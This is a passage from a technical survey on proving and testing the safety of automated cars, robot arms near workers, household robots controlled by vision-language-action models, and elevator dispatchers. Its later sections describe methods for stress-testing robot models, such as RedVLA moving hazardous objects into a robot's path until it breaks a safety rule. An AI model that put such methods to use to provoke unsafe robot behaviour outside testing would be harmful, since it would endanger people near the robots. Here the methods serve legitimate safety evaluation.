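If a neural network locates the person, its running time is part of the reaction time. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that safety standards require the worst-case running time to be used. Each extra tenth of a second adds 16 centimetres to the distance the person can walk before the robot reacts. The framework leaves out the robot's stopping distance because it is meant to slow the robot down and avoid stops, so the calculated distance includes no room for a stop if one is needed. The calculation also has no term for a network that fails to detect the person at all.

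### Reasonable drivers and unpredictable workers

The car rule subtracts the front car's 25 metres of braking distance from the gap that the rear car needs, because the front car cannot stop instantly. The robot rule instead adds the person's movement to the gap, since the person may walk straight at the machine and keep walking while it brakes.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based RSS on the *duty of care*, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They point out that no car can guarantee its own safety. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on all sides, can do nothing if they all close in. They therefore aim to ensure that an automated car never causes an accident, and ask it to make up for other drivers' mistakes only within reason. Five informal principles describe what everyone owes everyone else:

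- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

According to Hasuo, this also helps settle who is liable after a collision, since liability falls on whoever did not follow the principles. A carmaker could then use the recorded distances and speeds to show that its car had followed them.

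The robot rule gives a worker who ignores a floor marking the same 1.20 metres as one who follows instructions. This is practical because an arm stops quickly. But a car at 30 km/h that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² takes about 2.6 seconds to stop, during which a person can walk about 4 metres. If drivers had to allow for every pedestrian walking that far into the road, they could hardly use a street with a pavement.

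RSS has a much smaller margin for pedestrians. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example, a person standing on a residential street may set off in any direction, accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow to a stop at the same rate. That takes half a metre, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. If the person is standing on the pavement at a red light, RSS allows the car to proceed as if they will stay there, but it must still brake if they step out at a safe distance.

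The robot rule does depend on one assumption about human behaviour, that people approach at a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover the distance in the example before the arm stopped. People can also lunge or reach faster than they walk.

### Unknown brakes and icy roads

The car rule needs the braking rates of both cars, which nobody knows exactly. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) raises this objection. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, supported the project. The front car may have better tyres or stronger brakes than average, and the rear car's brakes may be hot, wet or worn. Slope, curves and road surface also affect braking, and one car may be on cleared tarmac while the other, slightly to the side, is on ice.

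Cautious values make the rule safer but less useful. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap in the first example would grow from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. Koopman and colleagues calculated gaps for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under a range of braking abilities. With good brakes on both cars, the gap was typically a few tens of metres. With the rear car on ice and the front car on an excellent surface, it was 727 metres. A car that always kept a gap of a few tens of metres would be unsafe in winter, but drivers would not accept one that always kept 727 metres.

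Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose both cars are again travelling at 20 m/s, but the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The front car takes so much longer to stop that the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car keeps accelerating for half a second after the front car starts braking, so it is 0.75 metres closer when it starts to brake. It is still the faster car at that point, and by the time it has slowed to the front car's speed, it has gained almost 1.9 metres in total. If the cars started closer together than that, they collide, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear car brakes more gently, and Koopman and colleagues supply an extra formula for it.

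To handle the uncertain braking rates, they suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as "flat and dry" or "steep with possible ice". In each region, the braking rates have known limits and the proof holds. The car uses weather data, maps and its own measurements to decide which region it is in. The only remaining uncertainty is whether it has chosen the right one.

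This objection applies less to a robot arm bolted to a factory floor. The manufacturer can measure how quickly the arm stops, and ice doesn't affect the result. Stopping still depends on the load and how far the arm is extended, so the measurements have to include the heaviest part it will carry. The least certain number is the person's speed, for which engineers use a value from a standard.

### What goal-aware RSS adds

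A car that only keeps a safe distance from others may not reach its destination. The National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* gives the example of a car that has to make an emergency stop at a certain spot on the shoulder, two lanes away, with other cars in the way. Under plain RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety), the car keeps a safe gap but finds no room to change lanes and misses the spot.

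Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, extended the rules so that a proof covers reaching the goal as well as avoiding collisions. They write a claim about a manoeuvre as

$$[P]\ \alpha\ [Q] : S$$

which means that if condition $P$ holds when the manoeuvre $\alpha$ begins, then $\alpha$ comes to an end, $Q$ holds at that point, and $S$ holds throughout. For the emergency stop, $Q$ is "at rest at the chosen spot" and $S$ includes the safe distances. The task is to find $P$.

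Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, explain how this works by splitting the manoeuvre into four parts: preparing to merge, changing to the middle lane, changing to the shoulder, and stopping. Engineers start with the last part. To stop at the intended spot from speed $v$, the car needs at least $v^2/(2b_{\min})$ of road, which is 50 metres at 20 m/s. The change to the shoulder must therefore end with at least that much road left. This gives the condition for starting that change, which becomes part of the goal for the change to the middle lane, and so on back to the first part. Under the finished rule, the car may have to speed up and merge ahead of another car, or brake and let it go by, whereas plain RSS would only make it keep back.

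The proof that the car reaches its goal assumes that the other cars keep a constant speed. Because they may not, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, added plain RSS as a fallback. If the others hold their speed, the car reaches its goal without a collision. If one of them brakes, the car is no longer guaranteed to arrive, but it still won't collide, provided that nobody runs into it from behind. In simulations with a prototype planner from Mazda, there were no collisions, and the car reached its goal in every setting in which the others did not brake. In two of the runs they describe, the car still reached its goal after another car's braking interrupted the plan.

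There is little sign that RSS is used outside roads. Eberhart and colleagues mention interest from robotics and the drone industry, but no application. Ships look like the closest match because the COLREGs also divide duties between the parties, although a ship could not simply brake to avoid a collision. The obstacle for robot arms is that workers have no agreed duties towards them that engineers could build into a proof. The method of working backwards from a goal may be easier to transfer because it does not depend on traffic rules. But the National Institute of Informatics says that working out the rules for one complex driving scenario takes a few weeks, and a robot that does many different jobs would need many such rules.

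### Searching for dangerous worker behaviour

The separation formula protects people only if the sensors, layout and software of a real workplace enforce it. Testing this in simulation requires varying what a worker does, whereas the earlier searches varied pedal positions, obstacles or the paths of other ships. If a job has eight steps and a worker could do any of ten things at each, there are 100 million possible sequences, each with many possible routes and walking speeds. Most of these sequences are unrealistic, but simulating only the correct one would miss the mistakes that hurt people, such as reaching back for a forgotten part.

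Huck, Ledermann and Kröger narrow the search for hazardous worker behaviour in three ways in *Testing Robot System Safety by Creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021). They leave out sequences that the workflow makes impossible, try small deviations from the instructed behaviour before large ones, and use a risk score to guide the search towards dangerous runs. They tested the method on a job that a worker shares with a robot arm and a mobile robot. In a related study from the same year, *Virtual Adversarial Humans Finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, simulated workers learned to provoke unsafe situations in six example workplaces. The researchers intend this approach to supplement conventional hazard analysis, which it cannot replace.

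Starting with small deviations serves much the same purpose as the probability model in adaptive stress testing. A person is more likely to skip one step than to do five in the wrong order, and engineers can use that fact without estimating either probability. The ordering is crude, though, because some small deviations are rare and some large ones, such as leaving in the middle of a job, happen every day.

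Choosing the score also takes some care. Distance alone is a poor guide, because touching a stationary arm is a normal part of the work. A requirement could instead be that whenever a person is within 0.1 metres, the arm moves at less than 0.01 m/s:

$$G(d > 0.1\ \text{or}\ v_r < 0.01)$$

Under the usual rules, the score at each moment is the larger of $d - 0.1$ and $0.01 - v_r$. If a hand is 0.3 metres from the arm, the score is 0.2 whether the arm is barely moving or moving at 2 m/s, so the score doesn't guide a search toward the much more dangerous situation. Using the actual distance minus the required distance $S_p$ as the score avoids this, because $S_p$ grows with the arm's speed.

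A search of this kind is most useful for finding problems that the formula leaves out. For example, a worker might walk up to a stopped arm, crouch behind a pallet where the scanner cannot detect them, and still be there when the arm restarts. A simulation with a realistic scanner model could reveal this hazard, but the distance terms in the formula would not.

### A filter around a learned controller

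RSS fits naturally into the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller takes over from a complex one when safety is at stake. Hasuo describes a decision module that checks the safe distance and a backup controller that carries out the braking response. The complex controller can be a learned black box, because the proof covers only the decision module and the backup controller.

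Kobayashi and colleagues worked out how early a backup controller must take over from a learned one for a car to stop before a given point. Their decision module runs in cycles and allows for the possibility that the learned controller might accelerate as hard as possible for the next two. If a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and the car is travelling at 10 m/s, with a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 metres to stop. After two cycles of full acceleration, it would have covered about 2 metres and would need another 13.5 to stop, so the backup must take over when 15.6 metres remain.

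Returning control can also cause problems, because the two controllers might alternate endlessly. Eberhart and colleagues require a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it away. They also describe a counter that limits the number of switches and a timer that keeps the backup in charge for a minimum time.

Althoff's group in Munich, which also built the ship controller that can choose only rule-compliant actions, made such a filter for robot arms. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, call it a shield. In every control cycle it does the following:

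1. Work out the arm's movement for the next short step, as the learned controller wants it.
2. Add a braking movement that follows the same path until the arm is at rest.
3. Calculate all the space that the arm could occupy during both movements, and all the space that each part of a person's body could reach in that time at up to 1.6 m/s.
4. If these spaces do not overlap at any time, carry out the step. If they do, carry out the braking movement from the last cycle that passed the check.

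The arm starts at rest, which is safe, and never takes a step without a verified way to stop. By induction, it stays safe at all later times, as in the proof for cars.

Suppose the end of the arm is moving straight at a person at 1 m/s, can stop in 0.2 seconds, and has a control cycle of 4 milliseconds. It would travel about 10 centimetres before stopping, and the person could cover about 33 in that time. The learned controller may therefore continue until they are about 43 centimetres apart, plus an allowance for measurement errors. An arm moving sideways or away can be closer to the person, because the calculation uses its actual path. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that methods of this type can let a robot keep working when a person is about 20 centimetres away.

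The shield's drawback is that it also stops the arm for people who had no intention of touching it. Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with recorded human movements and found that using it during training improved the learned controller's performance, because collisions no longer cut training runs short. Once the controller has learned its task, however, every stop takes time, and a busy workplace will have more stops.

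### Allowing gentle contact

An arm that stops before every contact cannot hand someone a part, so robot standards also allow *power and force limiting*, in which the arm may touch a person if it moves slowly enough not to hurt them. SARA shield, the newer shield from Thumm and colleagues, works this way.

They point out problems with two simpler methods. Detecting a contact from the motor currents and then stopping is too slow to reduce the first peak of force much. The standard also permits treating any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, but a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at that speed, and the rule holds only for blunt shapes. Staying below that speed also slows the robot's work, since a movement that takes one second at 1 m/s takes four seconds at 0.25 m/s.

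The safe speed depends strongly on whether the person can move away. A robot arm pushes a free hand aside but crushes one that it presses against a table. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which the impact speed that caused serious skin injuries was 5 to 20 times as high in free contact as in clamped contact. If clamping at 0.1 m/s were just acceptable, free contact might be acceptable at 0.5 m/s or more. A robot that treats every contact as possible clamping therefore moves much more slowly than it needs to.

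SARA shield accepts a planned movement if, at every moment, one of these conditions holds for each part of the arm and each part of the body:

- They cannot touch.
- They can touch but clamping is impossible, and the arm's kinetic energy is below the limit for free contact.
- Clamping is possible, and the energy is below the much lower limit for clamping.

The shield can rule out clamping a hand against a table, for instance, by showing that the hand cannot reach the table, that the gap between arm and table stays wider than the hand, or that every point of the arm section is moving away from the table. This last check must cover more than the nearest point, because one end of a section can swing towards the table while the other moves away. The shield also checks for clamping between two sections of the arm, and treats body parts that could be caught together, such as two hands, as one larger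 part.

In Thumm and colleagues' experiments, the contact energy stayed below the injury limits, and the robot performed significantly better than with earlier safe methods. This comparison doesn't show how much performance the robot loses relative to an arm with no safety filter.

The guarantee again assumes that the system can locate the person to within a fixed error and has a model of every fixed object that could trap someone. A heavy trolley that a colleague parks next to the robot would not be in that model. Thumm and colleagues also assume that people do not actively move into a painful contact, so the impact speed never exceeds the arm's own speed. If someone walks at 1.6 m/s into an arm moving towards them at 0.25 m/s, the impact speed is 1.85 m/s. For the same moving mass, that gives about 55 times the energy used in the calculation.

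This last assumption resembles the reasoning in RSS. If the arm must stop before any contact, the proof only has to assume a limit on how fast people move. If contact is allowed, the proof must also assume that people behave sensibly, which a worker who stumbles or is looking the other way may not do.

### What a stop does not solve

If an arm has already trapped a person's hand against a table, stopping may be the wrong response, because the arm holds its position and the hand stays trapped. Braking along the planned path can even make things worse, since an arm that needs 10 centimetres to stop may move that much closer to the table. SARA shield limits the force only during roughly the first half-second of contact. Thumm and colleagues say engineers have to add a separate reaction for the steady pressure that follows, which could, for example, make the arm back away or give way when pushed.

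The danger area around a robot arm also depends on what the arm is carrying. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* includes the tool and any attached parts in the space that a robot may sweep through as it stops. A metre-long panel in the gripper can hit someone the arm alone could not reach.

The panel may also come loose. If the gripper loses its hold while the arm brakes hard from 2 m/s, the panel keeps moving at that speed. From a height of 1 metre, it takes about 0.45 seconds to fall and lands about 0.9 metres away. A worker could be standing there and still be at a safe distance according to the formula. Gentler braking reduces this risk but lengthens the stopping time, so the robot needs more separation.

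Injury limits also depend on shape. Thumm and colleagues set a separate energy limit for each part of the arm, because a sharp edge does more damage than a rounded cover at the same speed. When a gripper picks up a knife, its limit drops sharply. In a factory where the arm always handles the same component, engineers can set the limit in advance. General-purpose robots with large learned models are meant to pick up whatever a person asks for, so they would first have to recognise when they are holding something dangerous.

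## Robots controlled by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary words into robot movements. Examples are π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, NVIDIA's GR00T, and the openly available OpenVLA and SmolVLA. A person can tell a robot arm controlled by such a model to put the lid on a box and then to wipe the table.

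Methods developed for cars are hard to apply to household robots because a robot's requirements depend on its instructions. A car's task is always to get somewhere, so the same formulas about speed and distance apply on every trip. If a household robot pours water out of a glass, that is a failure when it was told to carry the glass but correct when it was told to empty it.

These robots can also cause more kinds of harm. A robot in a kitchen can crush an egg, pour water on a laptop or put salad in a bowl that held raw chicken, all without hitting anyone. Sometimes the harm depends only on the order of actions, as when a robot lifts a jar before closing it. Clearance, which is used to score drones and legged robots, is little help here because the arm has to touch things to do its job.

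### From a rule to an automaton

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, wrote safety requirements for 200 simulated household tasks in *finite-trace temporal logic* (LTL$_f$). It has "always", "eventually" and "until", like STL, but no time limits in seconds, and its building blocks are facts that are either true or false at each step. A program reads these facts from the simulator:

- An object is *dropped* if it has fallen to within 5 centimetres of the floor.
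- It is *upright* if it tilts by less than a limit, which is 15 degrees for containers of liquid and 30 or 45 for other things.
- A liquid is *spilled* if more than 15 percent of its simulated particles have left the container.
- One object is *on* another if it rests on it.

One group of tasks has the rule that a container must stay on the table until its lid is on. With a box as the container, the formula is

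$$\big(on(box, table)\ W\ on(lid, box)\big)\ \text{and}\ G\,(\text{not } dropped(box))$$

$W$ is the "weak until" operator. The left side must hold until the right side becomes true, but the right side never has to become true. With the ordinary "until", a robot that did nothing would break the rule, because the lid would never go on.

Before the run, a program translates each part of the formula into a *finite automaton*, which is always in one of a few states and changes state by fixed rules. The automaton for the lid rule needs three states. The table shows its next state for each situation.

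| Current state | Lid on the box | No lid, box on the table | No lid, box off the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Free | Waiting | Violated |
| Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Suppose the robot picks up the lid at step 150, lets it fall beside the box at step 240 and lifts the box at step 310. The automaton stays in "Waiting" until step 310, then switches to "Violated" and remains there even if the robot puts the box down again. If the robot had placed the lid correctly at step 240, the automaton would have switched to "Free", which allows lifting the box. Unlike a safety filter, the automaton never intervenes, so a run can violate the rule and still complete the task.

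The formula has a gap because "Free" is permanent, so a run still counts as safe if the lid slides off while the robot is carrying the box. A stricter version, $G\,(on(box, table)\ \text{or}\ on(lid, box))$, would require the lid to be on the box whenever the box is off the table.

An automaton's verdict also doesn't show how close a safe run came to failing, so it can't guide a search toward failures. If a glass of water must not tilt by 15 degrees or more, a run that reaches 2 degrees and one that reaches 14 are both labeled safe, whereas the STL formula $G(tilt < 15)$ would score them +13 and +1. A condition such as "the lid is on the box" is harder to score than tilt, although the distance between lid and rim could serve as a substitute.

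The automaton also has the advantage of showing which rule the robot broke and at which step. It doesn't compare degrees with percentages, so it avoids the scale problem. A robustness score also shows the decisive moment, when the margin is lowest, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give that moment to their language model as a hint for the next test.

### What ManiGuard found

The 200 tasks fall into six families: taking an object out of clutter (55 tasks), putting something into a drawer or cabinet (35), capping a container before moving it (30), unstacking (28), closing a jar before lifting it (26), and wiping a dusty container before pouring food into it (26). Each task has five versions: the original, one with a recoloured object, one with a reworded instruction, one with the objects moved, and one in a different room. All five use the same formula. Each of seven models attempted these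 1,000 scenarios three times, and further experiments brought the total to more than 23,000 runs.

Three of the seven models were the versions their developers had released. The other four, including tuned copies of those three, had received extra training on 8,000 demonstrations. Peng and colleagues kept only demonstrations that completed the task and in which the automata detected no violation. The table compares the three models before and after this tuning, on the original versions of the tasks. Its figures are percentages derived from the rates and counts that Peng and colleagues published.

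| Model | Touched a relevant object | Violated a rule, all runs | Violated a rule, runs with contact | Completed the task safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41 → 84 | 22 → 18 | 54 → 21 | 0.3 → 29.8 |
| π0 | 56 → 96 | 17 → 24 | 30 → 25 | 0.2 → 27.0 |
| SmolVLA | 33 → 89 | 17 → 37 | 51 → 42 | 0 → 7.5 |

Before tuning, the models broke no rule in 78 to 83 percent of runs, but in half to four fifths of those safe runs, the robot never touched anything relevant to the task. Tuning made every model safer once it touched something, but it also made contact much more common. As a result, the overall violation rate rose for π0 and SmolVLA, even though both handled objects more safely than before.

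After tuning, 6 to 21 percent of successful runs broke a rule, depending on the model. This range understates how often the models broke rules on other tasks because it includes the clutter family, which supplied most of the successes and in which no model ever broke a rule. Outside that family, 12 of π0.5's 59 successful runs and 30 of π0's 58 were unsafe. Surprisingly, thousands of attempts to pull objects out of dense tableware produced no violations. The rules may be too lenient there, since a cup on a shelf counts as fallen only if it tilts by more than 45 degrees, and one that lands upright on the table doesn't count as dropped.

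The tuned models had trained on the tasks they were tested on, so unfamiliar tasks cannot explain their low scores. π0.5's share of safe completions fell from 29.8 to 21.8 percent in a different room. On the cabinet tasks, π0.5 almost never finished safely, whether it had seen 8 or 40 demonstrations of the same kind per task.

Peng and colleagues also trained separate copies of the models with the safety rule included in the instruction. Among runs with contact, stating the rule in words raised π0.5's share of safe runs from 61 to 74 percent on the jar tasks but lowered it from 70 to 62 percent on unstacking. Giving the model the formula instead of the sentence had similarly mixed effects, so engineers can't count on a model to obey a rule just because the instruction contains it.

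The researchers compared simulation with a physical arm for three models on clutter and cabinet tasks, in twelve combinations with 30 runs each. The share of successful runs in simulation correlated strongly with the share on the physical arm (0.91), as did the share of safe completions (0.88), but the violation rates were essentially uncorrelated (0.09). This may be partly because the simulated violation rate hardly varies in the clutter tasks, which made up half the combinations. The physical runs were also judged by human operators instead of the automata, which need information that only the simulator supplies.

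### Other ways to judge a run

*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) also uses automata, but adds them to 90 existing tasks, 50 in kitchens and 40 on tabletops. Its automata reset once the robot recovers from a violation, so they can count repeated violations and measure how long each lasts. To avoid rewarding inaction, SafeManip divides the number of violations of a rule by the number of times the rule applied. A robot that grasps ten objects and loses its grip on one therefore scores 0.1 on the rule about stable grasps, and a robot that never grasps anything gets no score on that rule.

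The study tested seven models, with 50 runs per task. On the tabletop tasks, models that succeeded more often also broke fewer rules. The kitchen tasks showed the opposite tendency, but with only five models it was not statistically significant. The result was stronger for plating and serving food, where successful runs had about 0.10 violations per occasion, compared with 0.06 for all runs. In these tasks, robots often reached the goal through unsafe contact.

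OopsieVerse replaces formulas with damage. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give each object 100 health points and subtract damage from impacts, heat and liquid as the run proceeds. The mechanical damage in one step is

$$d = \Lambda\,\max(\alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - E,\ 0)$$

where $F_{\parallel}$ is the contact force along the direction in which the object accelerates, as in a knock, and $F_{\perp}$ is the remaining force, as in a squeeze. $E$ is the load the object can withstand, $\Lambda$ sets how quickly it breaks beyond that, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two kinds of force. An egg has a low $E$ and a high $\Lambda$. GR00T opened a simulated microwave door in 92 percent of runs but did so without damage in only 4 percent. It turned on a stove in 88 percent, and without damage in 8 percent.

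Balaji and colleagues also trained models on demonstrations with and without attention to damage, a comparison that ManiGuard lacks. They tested the models on a physical arm, running each model 20 times over two tasks. A model trained on demonstrations that human operators recorded without seeing damage readings behaved unsafely in 75 percent of runs. One trained only on nearly damage-free demonstrations did so in 15 percent and completed the task about as often. The test is small, but it suggests that filtering the training data improves safety.

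Damage scores can't express a rule about order, such as putting the lid on first. They also can't guide a search until something is damaged, because the "max" in the formula means that a run that squeezes an egg almost to breaking point loses no points, just like one that barely touches it.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) is closer to the methods used for cars. It expresses requirements for robot arms in STL and calculates robustness scores for runs on existing tasks. The requirements cover excessive contact, disturbed bystander objects and unstable grasps. Fifteen models completed more than 90 percent of tabletop tasks, yet 18 to 28 percent of their runs were unsafe.

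The oldest of these tools, *VLATest* (2024), varies the scene much more but uses a cruder test. It checks only whether the robot completed the task, so a robot that breaks a glass along the way still passes. It used ten operators to generate 18,604 scenes and ran seven models on them, which took more than 580 hours on graphics processors. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) gives average success rates of 12.4, 6.0, 1.2 and 0.5 percent for VLATest's four tasks. The models tested are now two years old.

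### Searching for failures

ManiGuard, SafeManip, OopsieVerse and SafeVLA-Bench evaluate runs on fixed sets of tasks, while VLATest generates its scenes largely at random. None of these five tools uses the result of one run to choose the next, as several newer search-based tools do.

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, look for scenes in which a robot fails to pick up an object. The search can change which of seven objects is on the table, where it lies and how it is turned. One version works like this:

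1. Generate random candidate scenes and simulate the one that differs most from those already tried.
2. Once there have been both successes and failures, train a simple surrogate model, such as a decision tree, to predict failures.
3. Generate new candidates and rank them by how different they are from earlier scenes. Simulate the first one that the surrogate predicts will fail, or the most different one if it predicts no failures.
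4. Retrain the surrogate after each simulation.

The measured success rate of GR00T N1.6 fell from 64.4 to 34.7 percent with this approach. As with other guided searches, the lower figure depends on which cases the search tested, so it is not an estimate of the robot's reliability.

Other tools use evolutionary search. *Eva-VLA* (2025) looks for the most disruptive object positions, lighting and printed patches. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) divides the possible object positions into a 25-by-25 grid and looks for failures throughout it, to avoid finding the same one repeatedly. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies the same family of methods. However, FATE-VLA, Eva-VLA and VoxelSBFL define a failure as an uncompleted task. This includes a robot that stops in front of an apple it was meant to fetch, but not one that knocks a knife onto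 the floor while fetching the apple.

RedVLA does search for safety violations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, add a hazardous or fragile object to an ordinary scene and move it until the robot does something unsafe:

1. Record the path of the robot's hand during normal runs.
2. Place the object where the hand travels, grasps or moves back and forth, and check that the task is still possible.
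3. Run the model. If the aim is a collision, find the point where the hand came closest to the object. If the aim is a wrong grasp, find the nearest point where the gripper closed.
4. Move the object towards that point, with a smaller step if it would overlap something else. Repeat until the robot breaks the rule.

Within ten rounds, this produced the intended violation in 95.5 percent of trials with π0.5 and 64.9 percent with OpenVLA. OpenVLA is the weakest of the six models tested, and it probably looks safer because, like ManiGuard's untuned models, it often doesn't get far enough to do harm.

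The distance between hand and object guides this search much as clearance guided Surrealist. Distance works as a guide to collisions and wrong grasps, but there is no equally obvious measure for a rule such as "lid on before lifting". Some of the violations may also have been hard to avoid, because the search moves the object towards the robot's path, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot can still do the task safely after each move.

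None of these tools does everything that gearbox falsification does. SafeVLA-Bench has the formulas and robustness scores, and RedVLA has a search, which so far is guided only by geometry.

| Tool | What varies | What decides | Searches for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiGuard | Five set versions of 200 tasks | Automaton | No |
| SafeManip | 90 existing tasks | Automaton that resets | No |
| OopsieVerse | 32 tasks | Damage score | No |
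| SafeVLA-Bench | Existing tasks | STL robustness score | No |
| VLATest | Randomly generated scenes | Task completed or not | No |
| FATE-VLA | Object, position, orientation | Task completed or not | Yes |
| RedVLA | Position of an added object | Safety rule broken or not | Yes |

Combining the two looks feasible, since both already use LIBERO, a common set of tabletop tasks. The main drawback would be the computing time. The 21,000 runs in ManiGuard's main test took 1,326 hours of graphics-processor time, almost four minutes each. At that rate, the 1,500 simulations that the ARCH-COMP competition allows per trial would take about 95 hours on one processor to test a single requirement.

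### Using the formula to steer

A robustness score can also steer the robot during the task. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vision-language-action model with two parts. GPT-5.4, a general vision-language model, translates the instruction into an STL formula, and a mostly conventional controller carries it out.

The formula consists of rules that must always hold, such as staying away from a laptop, and goals with time windows, such as opening a drawer and then placing a cup in it. A program splits it into one subtask per goal and attaches all the permanent rules to each. For every subtask, a planner calculates a path without collisions. Ten times a second, the controller then chooses the movements for the next 1.6 seconds that minimise

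$$\text{distance from the path} + \text{effort} - \lambda\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the robustness score of the predicted movement and $\lambda$ its weight. The robot therefore leaves the planned path if doing so gains enough safety margin. If the margin of a safety rule gets too small, or a time window passes without success, the language model receives a log of the recent scores and makes a new plan. In one test, a ketchup bottle kept a drawer from closing. The robot solved this in 11 of 20 trials with the log and in 4 of 20 without it.

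Torshizi and colleagues tested STeP on 49 simulated tasks with added rules about space, order and timing. STeP completed 80 percent of them safely, compared with 14 percent for SmolVLA and 20 percent for a version of STeP without formulas. The comparison with SmolVLA is not quite fair, because STeP read the exact positions of objects from the simulator, while a vision-language-action model works from camera images. The version without formulas had the same information as STeP, but it completed only 27 percent of the tasks even when rule violations were ignored, compared with 88 percent for STeP, so its low score is largely due to failure to complete the tasks at all. On a physical arm, where both versions located objects by camera, the formulas raised the rate of safe completion in all four kinds of task, by up to 45 percentage points.

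The formulas do not guarantee safety, since STeP still broke a rule in 20 percent of the simulated tasks. The results don't separate cases where the language model wrote a wrong formula from cases where the controller failed to follow a correct one. The explicit formula also lowers performance on ordinary LIBERO tasks, where STeP succeeded in 82 percent of runs and π0.5 in 97 percent. The controller looks only a short time ahead, so a deadline 30 seconds away hardly affects it until the last second or two, when a robot that has fallen behind can no longer catch up. The language model can only combine facts and skills from a fixed library, so a wholly new kind of task needs new programming.

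### A new formula for every task

These methods all depend on someone writing the right formula, and a robot that accepts any instruction could need a new one several times an hour. ManiGuard uses handwritten formulas, one for each family of tasks and two for the clutter family. These cover 200 tasks because the tasks within each family are so similar.

Huang and colleagues attach rules to the properties of objects. They wrote ten templates based on workplace-safety guidance and the US Food Code, the closest equivalents to traffic law for a kitchen robot. One template forbids contact between a contaminated surface and clean things until someone has sanitised the surface. It applies to chicken, fish and anything else listed as raw meat in a database of 262 kinds of objects and fixtures, so the rule covers a new food once someone adds it to that list. This method greatly reduces the work of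 writing rules that hold whatever the robot is doing, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular spill was intended.

When a rule depends on the instruction, a language model can write a formula for each instruction, as in STeP. Programs can also mine formulas from recorded data or written documents. Either method may produce a formula with errors that are easy to miss. The lid rule in ManiGuard looks right but allows the robot to carry an open box if the lid was on at any earlier point. An automaton that checks this formula correctly will still classify such a run as safe.

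In *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) remove the translation step during operation by giving the model a formula instead of a sentence. After special training, their model completed five tasks in a row in 62.3 percent of trials, about 14 percentage points more than a similar model with worded instructions. Without that training, formulas worked less well than words. The formulas came from the benchmark's existing task definitions, which a person who wants a table cleared at home would not have. They also described only the goal and added no safety rules.

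A correct formula is useful only if the robot can detect whether the conditions in it hold. Huang and colleagues' monitors get positions, contacts and object types directly from the simulator. In a real kitchen, the robot would have to detect from camera images that the chicken was raw and had touched the bowl.

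## Elevators, onboard machinery and construction machines

An elevator does the same job all day, so engineers don't have to write a new formula for every instruction, but nobody can say exactly what the right behaviour is. In a building with six elevators, a program called the *dispatcher* decides which one answers each call. Sending the nearest elevator may suit the person who pressed the button but delay ten people on another floor. No traffic code specifies which elevator to send, and the best choice depends on the number of floors, when people arrive and where the canteen is.

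Orona, a Spanish company with more than 250,000 elevator installations, tests its dispatchers in a commercial simulator called Elevate. The simulator needs a description of the building and a list of passengers, each with an arrival time, a starting floor, a destination and a weight. Short tests have exact expected results, for example that elevator 1 answers the first two passengers. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2024) explain in *Application of Quantum Extreme Learning Machines for QoS Prediction of Elevators' Software* that a full simulated day has no such expected results, so engineers run an older version or a different dispatcher on the same passengers and compare the results, mainly the average waiting time.

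The dispatchers in the Orona studies do not use AI. Most of the studies use the company's most common dispatcher, a conventional program. One uses a genetic algorithm, which improves random assignments by trial and error but does not learn from data. The elevator studies use machine learning only for testing.

### A test oracle learned from older software

Comparing two versions doubles the testing time. When Orona adds the real control computers, the simulation has to run in real time, so one full-day test takes two days. In a building that is already in use, engineers can't rerun the day with older software at all. Arrieta, Ayerdi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Build Test Oracles*, therefore trained a model to predict what the older version would have done. Their oracle, DARIO, works as follows:

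1. Divide each recorded test of the older version into five-minute windows, and note the passenger traffic and average waiting time in each.
2. Train a model to predict the waiting time from the traffic.
3. Run the new version and compare its waiting time $w$ in each window with the prediction $\hat w$:

$$v = \frac{\hat w - w}{\hat w}$$

4. Fail the test if $v$ is very low in any one window, moderately low for too long, or slightly low on average over the whole day.

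If the model predicts 20 seconds and passengers wait 30, $v$ is −0.5. Like a robustness score, $v$ could also guide a search.

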